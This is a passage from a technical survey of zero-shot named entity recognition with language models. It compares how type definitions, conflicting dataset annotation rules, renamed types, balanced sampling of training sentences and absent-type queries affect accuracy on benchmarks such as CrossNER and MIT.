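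With descriptions, the best of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 35. ZeroNER averaged 39 with about a sixtieth as many parameters. It did better than Qwen on general and biomedical text but worse on court judgments. ZeroNER's accuracy on JUDGE and STATUTE could fall when the descriptions became too detailed, and the best description for JUDGE was a single line about the judge presiding over the current case.

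OpenBioNER's own zero-shot results are less decisive. It averaged 52.9 on eight biomedical tests, ahead of GLiNER's 51.9, UniversalNER's 49.9 and GPT-4o's 43.3. Its lead over GLiNER depends on one small test with two rare types, where it scored 63.9 to GLiNER's 51.9. GLiNER averaged slightly higher on the other seven tests.

When Cocchieri and colleagues trained OpenBioNER on the target datasets, it averaged 83.8 on six of them. BioBERT, the model it is built on, averaged 84.2 without descriptions. As with GoLLIE, descriptions did not help overall once the model had enough labelled examples.

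### Newer language models with definitions

*PANER* (Rengarajan, Yan and Wang, 2025) applies SLIMER's definitions and guidelines to newer generative large language models. It puts all the types and their instructions into one prompt and has the model write a label after every word. With Llama-3.1-8B, the CrossNER average was 67.1 without the instructions and 68.6 with them. The AI score rose by 4.8 points, but the politics score fell by 3. This comparison used only 200 sentences from each set, so the 1.5-point gain in the average could be due to chance. The researchers also note that listing all the types together makes it hard to leave out guidelines that do harm.

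PANER's training data also makes its scores hard to compare with SLIMER's. Rengarajan and colleagues kept 423 types from Pile-NER, the same number Zamai and colleagues had before removing 32 to reduce overlap with the test sets. On BUSTER, whose types were not among the 423, PANER scored 33.6 with a 10-billion-parameter model, well below SLIMER's 45.3. PANER's newer and larger base model did not make up for the other differences between the systems, such as SLIMER asking about one type at a time.

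*GuideX* (2025) generates guidelines before labels, whereas UniversalNER generated its definitions and labels together. In *GuideX*, Llama-3.1-70B first extracts the key points of a text, then writes annotation guidelines, and finally marks the instances that fit them.

*Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) combines definitions with a prompt that contains the text twice. A large language model normally reads from left to right, so when it reaches "Paris" in "Paris released a new album", it has not yet read the words that show Paris is a person. By the second copy, it has read the whole sentence, and a small added component can classify each word without generating an answer. The system uses definitions both in the prompt and as vectors that the added component compares with each word.

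With Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, this method beat the previous best average on CrossNER and MIT by 7.9 points and ran more than 20 times as fast as comparable models that generate text. It also did better on 19 of 20 other datasets. The gain cannot be credited to definitions alone, because the system also uses a newer base model, new training data and a different way of producing labels. The training data does not overlap with the test datasets, but both it and CrossNER's sentences come from Wikipedia.

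The definitions can be very specific. One that Ewais and colleagues give for LOCATION covers place names, but also words such as "nearby" and "around". Annotators used the label similarly in the restaurant queries, where "closest" counts as a LOCATION. A user who knows what to look for can write such a definition without labelled data. Writing one for an existing test set, however, requires knowing how its annotators applied the label, which cannot be inferred from the name LOCATION alone.

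## When training datasets define the same type differently

When a model is trained on many datasets, the same type name often means different things in different datasets. Each group of researchers writes its own rules for what counts as a person, a location or a time, usually without planning to combine its data with anyone else's.

Datasets differ on whether a pronoun counts as a person. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2008) set the rules for ACE, a widely used collection of news, broadcasts and online posts. ACE annotators mark a person whether the text uses a name, an occupation ("the butcher"), a family relation ("dad") or a pronoun ("he"). MultiNERD leaves out pronouns, as Zhou and colleagues point out. ACE annotators also mark titles separately from names, so in the sentence about Ekeus, "U.N. official"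 would count as a mention of a person. In the 2003 news data, "official" belongs to no entity.

The definition of LOCATION also varies between datasets. Some put both "Paris" and "Times Square" under it. Others have a separate type for geo-political entities, such as cities and countries, and use LOCATION only for other places, such as mountain ranges and bodies of water.

Two datasets can disagree about the same sentence. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen, 2025) gives an example about APT32, a hacking group that sends malicious attachments by email. One dataset labels only the group's name, while the other also labels "malicious attachments" as malware and "spear-phishing" as a vulnerability. A model trained on both has to give two different answers to the same request.

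### Measuring the conflict

Yang and colleagues measured this kind of conflict by training a BERT-based tagger on one dataset and testing whether it found the same type in another. The table shows their results for LOCATION in OntoNotes and the 2003 news data (CoNLL-2003).

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | 4.64 | 65.05 | 8.66 |
| OntoNotes | CoNLL-2003 | 64.52 | 1.20 | 2.35 |

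Both models could recognize places, but they had learned to label them differently. The first model found about two thirds of the locations in OntoNotes, but fewer than one in twenty of its answers were correct, because it also labelled countries and cities as LOCATION. The second model found almost none of the locations in CoNLL-2003. Many of them are places such as New Zealand and Minnesota, which it had learned to label as geo-political entities.

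Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is There a One-Model-Fits-All Approach to Information Extraction?*, call this problem "definition bias". They trained a BERT-based model separately on each of eight datasets and tested it on all eight, counting only the types shared by the training and test datasets. The table gives F1 for five of the datasets, with training data in rows and test data in columns.

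| | ACE 2004 | ACE 2005 | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | WikiNeural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2004 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 35.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| ACE 2005 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 29.1 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 92.1 |
| OntoNotes | 32.5 | 21.2 | 60.6 | 89.7 | 61.2 |
| WikiNeural | 25.5 | 20.6 | 80.1 | 58.7 | 95.2 |

The model trained on CoNLL-2003, a news dataset, scored 92.1 on WikiNeural, which comes from Wikipedia. This was only 3 points below the model trained on WikiNeural. The CoNLL-2003 model scored 24.1 on ACE 2004, although ACE 2004 also contains news. The two ACE datasets are nearly interchangeable, but models trained on either one scored below 40 on the other three datasets. Similar annotation rules therefore seem to matter more here than similar subject matter.

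To reduce the effect of differences in the text, Huang and colleagues kept only test sentences that resembled the training data. This left just 71 sentences for the test from CoNLL-2003 to ACE 2004, but the score was almost the same without the filter, at 25.6.

They also calculated how well the datasets agree on each type, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.43 for locations, 0.41 for persons and 0.36 for organizations, but only 0.02 for facilities, such as buildings and airports. The datasets differ considerably even on the most familiar types, which helps explain why UniversalNER scored 21 points lower on the 2003 news data when it had not been trained on that data.

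Conflicting definitions can also make extra training data harmful. Jalocha and colleagues mapped the types in four cybersecurity datasets to four broad types: organization, system, vulnerability and malware. They trained a RoBERTa model on all four datasets and compared it with models trained on one dataset each.

| Tested on | Trained on that dataset only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | 0.63 | 0.52 |
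| AttackER | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| APTNER | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CyNER | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The combined model did worse than the single-dataset models on every dataset. One reason may be that AttackER includes general phrases such as "the malware" as entities, while CyNER mostly labels names, such as "Riltok". The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the single-dataset models learned the original, narrower types and the researchers merged their predictions afterwards. Jalocha and colleagues acknowledge that other effects of training may have contributed to the drop.

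### Learning the dataset instead of the type

When a type name has several meanings in the training data, training more strongly encourages a model to recognize the dataset and recall its rules, which GoLLIE's varied prompts were meant to prevent. The model can use the style of the text and the list of types in the prompt as clues. For instance, a request for PERSON, VEHICLE and WEAPON probably comes from ACE. The model can then include pronouns for ACE and leave them out elsewhere, without learning a general rule for when a user wants them.

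These clues can mislead the model on a new dataset. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained on the original, conflicting datasets labeled text from a held-out set of Chinese addresses with wrong types, and even with types the prompt had not requested. They attribute this to patterns the model had learned from other datasets with cities and locations.

Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can tie its answers to a dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Flan-T5 (11 billion) on several datasets and put the source dataset's name in each prompt. They asked about one type at a time so that the model could not identify the source from the list of types. During training, they sometimes replaced the name with a nickname made by spelling it backwards, such as "4002 ECA" for "ACE 2004".

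They then tested the models on the same passages with the true name, the nickname or a fake name. The table shows some of the results for Llama.

| Dataset | True name | Nickname | Fake name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2004 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 60.9 |
| ACE 2005 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 61.6 |
| WikiNeural | 96.0 | 95.9 | 83.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| TweetNER7 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.2 |

Across all eight datasets, a fake dataset name lowered F1 by an average of 12.6 points for Llama and 18.4 for Flan-T5. The drop was largest for the two ACE datasets, whose labeling rules differ most from the others'. The nicknames made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on the ordinary meaning of the dataset names. They had learned different labeling patterns for each dataset and used the name to select which to apply.

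The researchers gave the models source names during training, which made it easy to link habits to datasets. The experiment therefore does not show how strongly a model forms such links when it has to infer the source from the text.

### Naming the dataset in the prompt

If a model can learn to label each dataset differently, one remedy is to tell it which dataset each passage comes from. When Zhou and colleagues trained UniversalNER on human-annotated data, they added a line with the dataset's name before each passage. The same question about PERSON could then have different answers for ACE and MultiNERD without contradiction.

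This raised F1 on most of the familiar datasets, and by more on those that shared type names with others. Leaving aside rare types, whose scores varied a lot, only FACILITY (22.0 points) and TIME (12.4 points) gained more than 10 points. Both have conflicting definitions. In ACE, pronouns such as "it" can count as a FACILITY, but in OntoNotes they can't. In MultiNERD, TIME covers well-defined periods such as Christmas, while in OntoNotes it covers expressions such as "3 pm".

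The model has not learned the names of new datasets, so Zhou and colleagues leave out the dataset name in zero-shot tests. The model must then answer without a clue it relied on in training. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of dataset names by training one version of B2NER with the original type names and another with dataset names added. On held-out datasets in English and Chinese, the first averaged 60.5 and the second 58.8. A version trained with the new, standardized type names reached 65.1. Dataset names therefore gave no benefit outside the training datasets and may have lowered scores slightly.

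Jalocha and colleagues applied a similar idea to the model's design. Their network shared most of its weights across the four cybersecurity datasets but had a separate output layer for each, so the datasets did not need a common set of types. The model scored about as well as separate models did, but it gained no consistent benefit from the extra data, and a new dataset would need its own output layer.

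### Splitting and renaming the types

Yang and colleagues chose to remove the ambiguity from the type names. They collected 54 English and Chinese datasets, ran the cross-dataset test on every pair with similar types, and noted the low scores. They also used a program to find mentions that were labelled differently in two datasets that shared a type name. "Belgium", for example, might be a LOCATION in one and a geo-political entity in the other. The program also flagged mentions that one dataset left out or marked only in part.

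Four college students experienced in NER annotation then examined the conflicts and split the types where necessary. They found four main kinds of difference.

| What differs | Example | Names after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | LOCATION with or without cities and countries | LOCATION; LOCATION (WITHOUT GEO-POLITICAL ENTITY) |
| Span | ITEM with shorter or longer spans | ITEM NAME; ITEM DESCRIPTION |
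| Kind of mention | PERSON for names only, or also for pronouns and descriptions | PERSON; GENERAL MENTION OF PERSON |
| Granularity | PERSON in a dataset that also has WRITER | PERSON->OTHERS; PERSON->WRITER |

The new names had to be readable, with no abbreviations such as PER, and distinct enough to separate similar types. A subtype's name had to begin with the name of the broader type. The naming system also had to allow unusual combinations, such as PERSON OR GROUP.

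For example, ACE's annotators marked "he" and "a hunter" as PERSON, as well as names, so ACE's type was renamed GENERAL MENTION OF PERSON. In the sentence about Ekeus, the correct answer for PERSON is now "Ekeus" alone, while the answer for GENERAL MENTION OF PERSON also includes "U.N. official". The two answers no longer conflict because the model is asked for each type by a different name.

In CrossNER's literature set, PERSON excludes writers, and the new names are PERSON->WRITER and PERSON->OTHERS. In "Jane Austen wrote to Cassandra", Austen is PERSON->WRITER and Cassandra is PERSON->OTHERS. Under the old names, both women fit the ordinary meaning of PERSON.

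The finished list has more than 400 types. The four students needed only about 80 hours in total to make it, including training and group discussions, because they renamed whole types rather than relabeling sentences. They could ask a language model for suggestions, but made the final decisions themselves.

In *ESNERA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that manual mapping takes too much work to extend to many datasets, and propose an automatic method. They train a model on one dataset, run it on another and compare its labels with the second dataset's own. If the model marks 100 entities as ADDRESS and the second dataset labels 70 of them as geo-political entities, the similarity is 0.7. They combine this with a measure of how similar the entities are in meaning, and merge the two types if the combined score is high enough.

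Zhang and colleagues report little loss in accuracy after merging three Chinese datasets, and a gain on a small financial dataset they added to the mixture. But their method merges types, while the students mainly split them. Two types that overlap by 70% may still differ on the other 30%, so merging them can leave some of the conflict in the training data.

### How much the new names helped

Yang and colleagues made two other changes to B2NER's training. They selected a smaller, more varied set of examples and changed the list of types in the prompt from one example to the next. They then removed each of the three changes separately, then all three together. The table gives the average F1 on held-out datasets.

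| Version of B2NER-7B | English | Chinese | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 | – |
| Without standardized types | 62.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 4.6 |
| With dataset names instead of standardized types | 60.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 6.3 |
| Without selecting varied examples | 66.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 3.7 |
| Without changing type lists | 68.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| Without any of the three changes | 50.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 13.7 |

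The three separate losses of 4.6, 3.7 and 1.0 points add up to 9.3, but removing all three changes together led to a loss of 13.7. Each change probably compensates to some extent when another is missing. If the type names conflict, for example, a model benefits more from identifying the dataset by its list of types, and changing the lists makes this harder. Selecting fewer examples from each dataset may also give the model less opportunity to memorize that dataset's conventions.

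The loss from removing one change therefore shows what it adds when the other two are present. Standardized types alone might add more than 4.6 points, but Yang and colleagues did not test each change alone. The order of importance also depends on the language. Removing the standardized types lowered performance by 7.4 points in English but by 1.8 in Chinese, where the selection of examples mattered more.

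Some of the 4.6 points may come from the clearer names in the test sets, which also helped GPT-4, rather than from resolving conflicts in the training data. Training on the original names and testing with the new ones would help separate the two effects.

### Renaming types or writing guidelines

Guidelines can also specify that PERSON includes pronouns in one dataset but not in another. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chinese data, using guidelines written by their annotators, and also tried adding three labelled examples to the prompt. The scores are averages across held-out datasets.

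| Model, trained on Chinese data | Type names only | With guidelines | With three labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, original datasets | 52.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| B2NER | 57.9 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

B2NER without guidelines scored 1.4 points higher than the baseline with them, and Yang and colleagues conclude that their approach is more effective. But B2NER also benefits from how it selects examples and varies its type lists. In the earlier comparison, standardized types accounted for 1.8 points in Chinese, less than the 4.0 points that guidelines added to the baseline in this one. The Chinese results therefore do not show that renaming types alone is better than writing guidelines.

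Guidelines and the new names work well together. Guidelines raised B2NER's score by 4.4 points, slightly more than they raised the baseline's, so they must have given the model information that the new names did not.

A new name's main advantage is that it is short and hard to overlook. It appears in both the prompt and the model's answer. It also avoids a conflict between a familiar name and its new definition. Yang and colleagues add that detailed guidelines are hard to obtain and hard for language models to understand.

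But a type's name can include only a few rules. The ACE guidelines run to about 70 pages for seven types. Annotators do not mark "President" as a person in "She is running for President", because it refers to the job, but they do mark "the next President" in "Who will be the next President?" Names of fictional human characters count as persons, but animals' names do not. Guidelines can explain such exceptions, and a user with a new type can write guidelines without knowing B2NER's list of 400 names.

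Jalocha and colleagues write that merging the cybersecurity datasets would have been considerably easier if the original papers had included a few more sentences or examples for each type. But some of the published definitions were misleading. They matched AttackER's INFRASTRUCTURE with CyNER's SYSTEM because the descriptions seemed to fit, then found that CyNER's annotators had used SYSTEM much more narrowly.

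Some types cover such a mix of things that a better name or description can't make them match a type in another dataset. In DNRTI, TOOL covers malware as well as legitimate programs such as PowerShell and Word. APTNER's annotators often labelled the same malware as MALWARE. To make the two datasets agree, someone would have to relabel the mentions of TOOL one by one.

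## Which types the training data covers, and how unevenly

Training data can define every type clearly and still draw most of its examples from a few types. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common 1% of Pile-NER's 13,020 types account for 74% of the mentions.

| Types, by frequency | Number of types | Share of mentions | Average mentions per type | Some of the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
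| Top 1% | about 130 | 74% | about 1,400 | person, date, concept |
| Next 9% | about 1,170 | 19% | about 40 | county, cell, equipment |
| Remaining 90% | about 11,700 | 7% | 1 to 2 | pokemon, immune response, input device |

(The averages assume that the shares refer to the dataset's 240,725 entities.)

Most of Pile-NER's entity types appear only once or twice. Zamai and colleagues found 455 types with at least 100 examples.

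Older datasets have far fewer types and cover them unevenly. Yang and colleagues gathered 19 English training datasets with about 839,000 sentences. By their counts, 61% of these sentences come from four datasets that mark only people, places and organizations. In their Chinese collection, about half of the 581,000 sentences come from a single newspaper dataset with four types. They note that places in news have far more annotations than narrower types such as CITY.

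### Falling back on the common type

Each fine-tuning example changes the model slightly to make the correct answer more likely. If the training data contains thousands of people's names and nearly all are labelled PERSON, these changes add up to a strong tendency to give names that label. A test may then include both PERSON and SCIENTIST as entity types. "Marie Curie" fits both, and the model tends to choose PERSON because it was trained to give that label.

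GoLLIE made this mistake with scientists and political parties, and *GuideX* describes the same problem in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the human-annotated datasets used for GoLLIE. The newer model's F1 was 38.4 for SCIENTIST and 35.1 for POLITICIAN, but 75.4 for the generic type LOCATION and 81.6 for COUNTRY, also a generic type.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the weakness extends to rare types in general. They also scored other models on the 150 test types they had grouped by frequency in CALON's training data.

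| Model | F1, rarest third | F1, middle third | F1, most frequent third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALON | 58.8 | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| InstructUIE | 38.7 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
| GoLLIE | 37.9 | 39.5 | 48.4 |
| GNER | 36.1 | 42.7 | 48.7 |

The three older models score 5 to 13 points lower on the rarest types than on the most frequent ones, while CALON scores only 2.5 points lower. If rare types were simply harder, CALON should also score much lower on them, unless its many examples made up for the difficulty. The frequency counts come from CALON's data, so they only roughly approximate the frequencies in the other models' data.

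Common, broad types are still useful in training. *Large-Scale Label Interpretation Learning for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2024) found that models transferred particularly well to unseen types when their training included high-level categories. These experiments mostly gave the model a few labelled examples of the new types, so the benefit may differ in a zero-shot test. The aim is therefore to repeat PERSON and LOCATION less often while keeping them in the training data.

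### Selecting varied sentences

For B2NER, Yang and colleagues reduced this repetition by selecting a small part of their data. They created an empty pool for each entity type in each dataset, with room for up to 400 sentences, and went through the sentences in random order. For each type in a sentence, they compared the sentence with those already in that type's pool. They used cosine similarity to measure how close two sentences were in meaning. The chance of adding the new sentence x depended on its closest match in the pool:

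Probability of adding x = 1 − (highest similarity between x and any sentence in the pool)

Suppose the LOCATION pool contains three sentences and the next candidate is "Ekeus flew to Nairobi on Monday." Its similarity scores with those three are 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20. Only the highest score counts, so the sentence has a 15% chance of entering the pool. A question about a river, with a highest score of 0.35, would have a 65% chance.

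The sentence about Ekeus also mentions a person. If the sentence's closest match in the PERSON pool has a similarity of 0.90, it has a 10% chance of entering that pool. If each pool uses a separate random draw, the chance that the sentence enters at least one pool is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%. It would then join the training set with all its labels, including those for types whose pools it did not enter.

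The process ends when every pool is full or no sentences remain. Yang and colleagues also added up to 80 entity-free sentences from each dataset. They kept 51,907 of 1,419,161 examples, or 3.7%. The table shows the effect on some of the English datasets.

| Dataset | Entity types | Sentences before | Sentences after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyglotNER | 3 | 393,941 | 0 |
| MultiNERD | 16 | 130,623 | 4,659 |
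| WikiNeural | 3 | 92,720 | 1,140 |
| OntoNotes | 18 | 54,994 | 4,343 |
| BC4CHEMD (chemicals) | 1 | 30,488 | 480 |
| FindVehicle | 21 | 21,547 | 2,591 |
| FabNER | 12 | 9,421 | 1,741 |

The share of English sentences from the four datasets that mark only people, places and organizations fell from 61% to 11%. The types are still not equally common, because PERSON has a separate pool in every dataset that uses it, and sentences chosen for a rare type often mention people too.

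Without this selection, B2NER's average on held-out datasets was 3.7 points lower. To find out why it helped, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing Chinese training data:

- their own method, which balances the types and favours varied sentences
- random sentences for each type, which balances the types only
- random sentences from the whole collection

The proposed method had the highest peak score and random sampling from the whole collection had the lowest, so balancing the types and varying the text both seem to help. A stricter version that required more variety peaked with fewer sentences, but its best score was slightly lower than the proposed method's.

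With all three methods, accuracy was highest at a moderate amount of data and fell when the training set grew further. Yang and colleagues conclude that redundant examples make the model overfit, meaning that it learns details of its training data instead of patterns that carry over to new data. A larger set probably also meant more training steps, which can cause overfitting too. The comparison used only Chinese data, so the best size could be different for English.

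Wang and colleagues trained CALON on random subsets of its data, keeping the same mixture of 84 sources. Its average NER score rose by about 5 points between 100,000 and 500,000 examples, and later gains were smaller and less regular. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be chance. They also limited repetition by drawing examples as evenly as possible from the 84 sources and using none more than four times on average. The broader mixture may explain why extra data did less harm, though CALON is also a different kind of model and learned other tasks.

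### Type lists that never change

When prompts list all of a dataset's types, they also repeat the same list in every example from that dataset. For example, the prompts for Taobao, a set of Chinese product titles, always ask for types such as PRODUCT NAME and BRAND. Yang and colleagues observed that a model may memorize such a list without understanding the names in it. The list then becomes another clue to which dataset a sentence comes from.

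They made two changes to prevent this. First, they varied the number and order of the types in each prompt, while keeping those that the sentence contains. For the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", one prompt might list location, person and organization, and another might add miscellaneous and change the order. Second, they removed some types from both the prompt and the answer. If a prompt lists only location, the correct answer is "Baghdad" alone, and a model that repeats its usual answer will be wrong because it also returns "Ekeus".

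Together these changes added only 1 point to B2NER's average, and similar changes had made little difference to GoLLIE.

Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *IEPile*, found a related problem with the number of types listed in the prompt. They trained the Baichuan2 model on three datasets, always with the full list of types, and then tested it with either the full list or ten types at a time. Accuracy dropped substantially when the number of types differed from training. The model also tended to return something for every type listed. Only one of the three datasets was for NER, with 18 types, while the others covered relations and events.

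They addressed this by asking for only four to six types per prompt in both training and testing. A dataset with 18 types then needs three to five prompts per sentence, but each list is about as long as those in training. They also put similar types in the same prompt so that the model would learn to tell them apart. This helped with relations and events but made little difference for NER. SLIMER and UniversalNER avoid the problem of memorized lists because each of their prompts covers only one type.

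### How many types and examples a model needs

Zamai and colleagues measured how SLIMER's accuracy changed with the amount of training data. In one experiment, they increased the number of entity types and used ten examples for each type, five that contained entities of that type and five that did not. In another, they kept 50 types and changed the number of examples per type. They scored the models on CrossNER, MIT and BUSTER combined.

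Most of the improvement came with the first 20 types, only about 200 examples in total. Adding more types helped somewhat, but using more than two examples per type brought little or no benefit. Models trained on very few examples scored poorly, which Zamai and colleagues attribute to trouble with the output format, not an inability to identify entities.

Golde and colleagues measured a different kind of learning when they found that F1 for a type rises by 4 to 8 points with every tenfold increase in its training mentions, so their result need not conflict with this one. Zamai and colleagues had removed almost all the test types from SLIMER's training data, so extra examples of PROTEIN could teach the model how to read a request, where a span usually ends and how to format the answer, but not what counts as an ALBUM. A 7-billion-parameter model seems to learn the general task quickly, after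 which more examples of other types add little.

Golde and colleagues counted the training mentions of each type they tested. A model trained on more ALBUM examples encounters more kinds of album titles and more of the contexts they appear in, so its accuracy on that type can keep rising. Their model, GLiNER, may also depend more on such examples than the much larger SLIMER does.

This explanation could be tested directly by adding more and more examples of one test type to SLIMER's training data. If the explanation is right, the score for that type should keep rising while the scores for the others stay about the same. That result would mean developers should collect many examples of the types users will need, or a few examples of many types if they don't know which ones those are.

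One result from B2NER fits this explanation less well. When Yang and colleagues left Pile-NER out of the training data, the English average fell only from 69.8 to 69.5. The model already had 119 English types from other datasets, so it is not surprising that thousands more added little general skill. But Pile-NER contains nearly all the types in the English tests, so its examples should have helped with those. One possible reason they didn't is that Yang and colleagues had renamed the test types, so a name such as "person->writer" no longer matched the one in Pile-NER. The labels in Pile-NER may also have followed different rules from those in the tests.

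### Generating data for new subjects

Selecting from existing data can't supply types that the data lacks. *GuideX* presents a way to generate a schema, guidelines and labelled examples from unlabelled documents. Llama-3.1-70B does this in four steps:

1. It summarizes the document's main points, without a list of types to look for.
2. It arranges the information in a structured form, using the shortest possible pieces of the original text.
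3. It writes a definition for each type as a Python class, in the style of GoLLIE.
4. It fills these classes with entities from the document.

In the paper's example, an article about AI research mentions PyTorch and TensorFlow. The model creates a type called MachineLearningFramework, with fields for the name, the developer and a key feature, and fills them in for both frameworks. Because the result is Python code, a program can run it and discard answers that use an undefined type or the wrong fields. This check catches structural errors, but an entity given a valid but incorrect type can still pass.

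The researchers obtained 28,677 entity types from about 10,000 educational web pages. The most common type, SYMPTOM, occurs 1,820 times. With about 11 annotations per page, each type has only about four annotations on average, so most types are rare, as in Pile-NER.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this data, on human-annotated data, or on both in turn, and tested it on the usual seven sets.

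| Training data | Average F1 | MIT Movie | CrossNER Politics | CrossNER Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 40.9 | 31.9 | 21.7 |
| GuideX only | 37.1 | 31.6 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Human-annotated only | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 60.1 |
| GuideX, then human-annotated | 64.2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

GuideX's generated data alone raised the average score by 7 points, although the score on film queries fell by 9. Some of the gain may come from learning the task and its output format, since the base model had no instruction tuning. Human-annotated data alone raised the average by almost 33 points. The researchers attribute the difference partly to text length, since the human annotations cover single sentences, as the tests do, while GuideX uses whole documents.

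Adding the generated data to human annotations raised the average by 1.4 points, though the paper's summary reports a gain of nearly 2. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 without the generated data and 0.7 with it, so part of this gain could be due to chance. The gains in politics and science were larger, at 3.3 and 4.5 points.

Many of the test types were not new to the model. The researchers compared GuideX's type names with those in 35 datasets and found exact matches for 98 of 235 test types (42%). The overlap was above 90% for the CrossNER sets. They suggest that this overlap explains why the data helped most in subjects whose types were missing or only partly covered. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, because politics and science, which gained the most after human annotations, both belong to CrossNER.

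The gains for individual types better fit the idea that the generated data makes the model rely less on broad labels. The table compares models trained on human annotations alone with models trained on both those annotations and the generated data.

| Test set | Type | F1 without GuideX | F1 with GuideX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SCIENTIST | 38.4 | 51.2 |
| Politics | POLITICIAN | 35.1 | 44.4 |
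| Politics | POLITICAL PARTY | 58.6 | 65.3 |
| AI | LOCATION | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| Music | COUNTRY | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| Music | OTHER | 16.0 | 13.0 |

The narrow types improved by 7 to 13 points, while LOCATION and COUNTRY barely changed. The researchers credit the detailed guidelines. But the model without GuideX also had guidelines in its prompts, and the generated data probably contains examples of some of these narrow types. The improvement for SCIENTIST could therefore come from more examples of scientists, practice with a wider range of guidelines, or both.

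## What the model learns from non-entities and from imperfect labels

If every training question asks about a type that occurs in the passage, the training data has no examples where the correct answer is an empty list. When a model trained this way is asked for diseases in "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", it will tend to return something, perhaps "Baghdad".

Many questions in the usual tests should get an empty answer. CrossNER's science set has 17 entity types but only 5.7 mentions per sentence, so on average at least 11 of the 17 questions about a sentence have no matching entity.

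### Questions about absent types

Zhou and colleagues trained three versions of their 7-billion-parameter model on Pile-NER. They left absent-type queries out of the first version's training data. They drew the absent types evenly from all 13,020 names for the second version, and in proportion to their frequency in the data for the third.

| Absent-type queries | AI | Politics | Science | MIT Movie | MIT Restaurant | Average of all seven sets |
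|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 48.9 | 26.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 31.5 |
| Drawn evenly | 42.5 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 47.7 |
| Drawn by frequency | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 42.4 | 31.7 | 53.4 |

The 22-point difference between the first and last rows is larger than the effect of most other training choices in this field. How the absent types are drawn accounts for almost 6 of those points, probably because type frequencies in Pile-NER are so uneven. If every type is equally likely to be drawn, only about 1% of the absent-type queries concern the most common 1% of types, such as PERSON and DATE. The model then gets thousands of queries about PERSON, nearly all with entities in the answer, while most queries about rare types have an empty answer. It can learn to predict from the type name alone whether to return anything. Drawing types by frequency gives common and rare types a similar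 balance of empty and non-empty answers, so the model has to use the passage.

In a second experiment on Pile-NER, adding absent types to the training prompts mainly reduced invented entities. *GLiNER* reports that precision rose from 49.3 to 62.3 when half of the types in each prompt were absent from the text, while recall rose only from 58.1 to 59.7. Raising the share of absent types to 75% lowered F1 from 60.9 to 58.6 because the model missed more entities. *WhisperNER* (2024), which describes a speech recognition model that also tags entities, reports the best results with about 66% absent types, so the optimal share seems to vary somewhat between systems.

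GLiNER lost less than 8 points when its training prompts left out types absent from the text, while UniversalNER lost 22. One likely reason is that GLiNER compares every candidate span with every type in the prompt and learns from the pairs that do not match. Even if a prompt lists only types that are present, GLiNER learns that neither "heads for" nor "Baghdad" is a person. UniversalNER learns only from the entity lists it has to write.

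### Tagging every word

A model learns from an absent-type query that a passage contains nothing of a certain type, but it doesn't have to label the individual words that belong to no entity. Ding and colleagues wanted their model, GNER, to learn from those words too, so they had it rewrite the sentence with a tag on every word. Their prompts also include absent types, which they treat as a separate technique.

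They first compared several output formats. For the sentence "Ekeus met reporters in Baghdad and flew to New York", with the types person and location, the correct outputs would look like this:

| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| Entities only | `[Ekeus](person) [Baghdad](location) [New York](location)` |
| One word of context | `[Ekeus](person) met ... in [Baghdad](location) and ... to [New York](location)` |
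| Full context | `[Ekeus](person) met reporters in [Baghdad](location) and flew to [New York](location)` |
| Full context with tags | `Ekeus(B-person) met(O) reporters(O) in(O) Baghdad(B-location) and(O) flew(O) to(O) New(B-location) York(I-location)` |

In the last format, B marks the first word of a mention, I marks each later word in it, and O marks a word outside any mention.

Ding and colleagues trained a 780-million-parameter model, Flan-T5-large, on 10,000 examples from Pile-NER in each format. They tested it on 200 sentences from each CrossNER subject and measured three kinds of error:

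- **Missed entity:** the model treats an entity as ordinary text, for example by tagging "Baghdad" with O.
- **Wrong type:** the model gives an entity another type, such as PERSON for "Baghdad".
- **Wrong boundary:** the type is right but the span is not, as when the model marks only "York".

| Format | Missed entity (%) | Wrong type (%) | Wrong boundary (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities only | 7.8 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 59.0 |
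| One word of context | 7.6 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 60.3 |
| Full context | 7.7 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 61.0 |
| Full context with tags | 7.5 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 61.8 |

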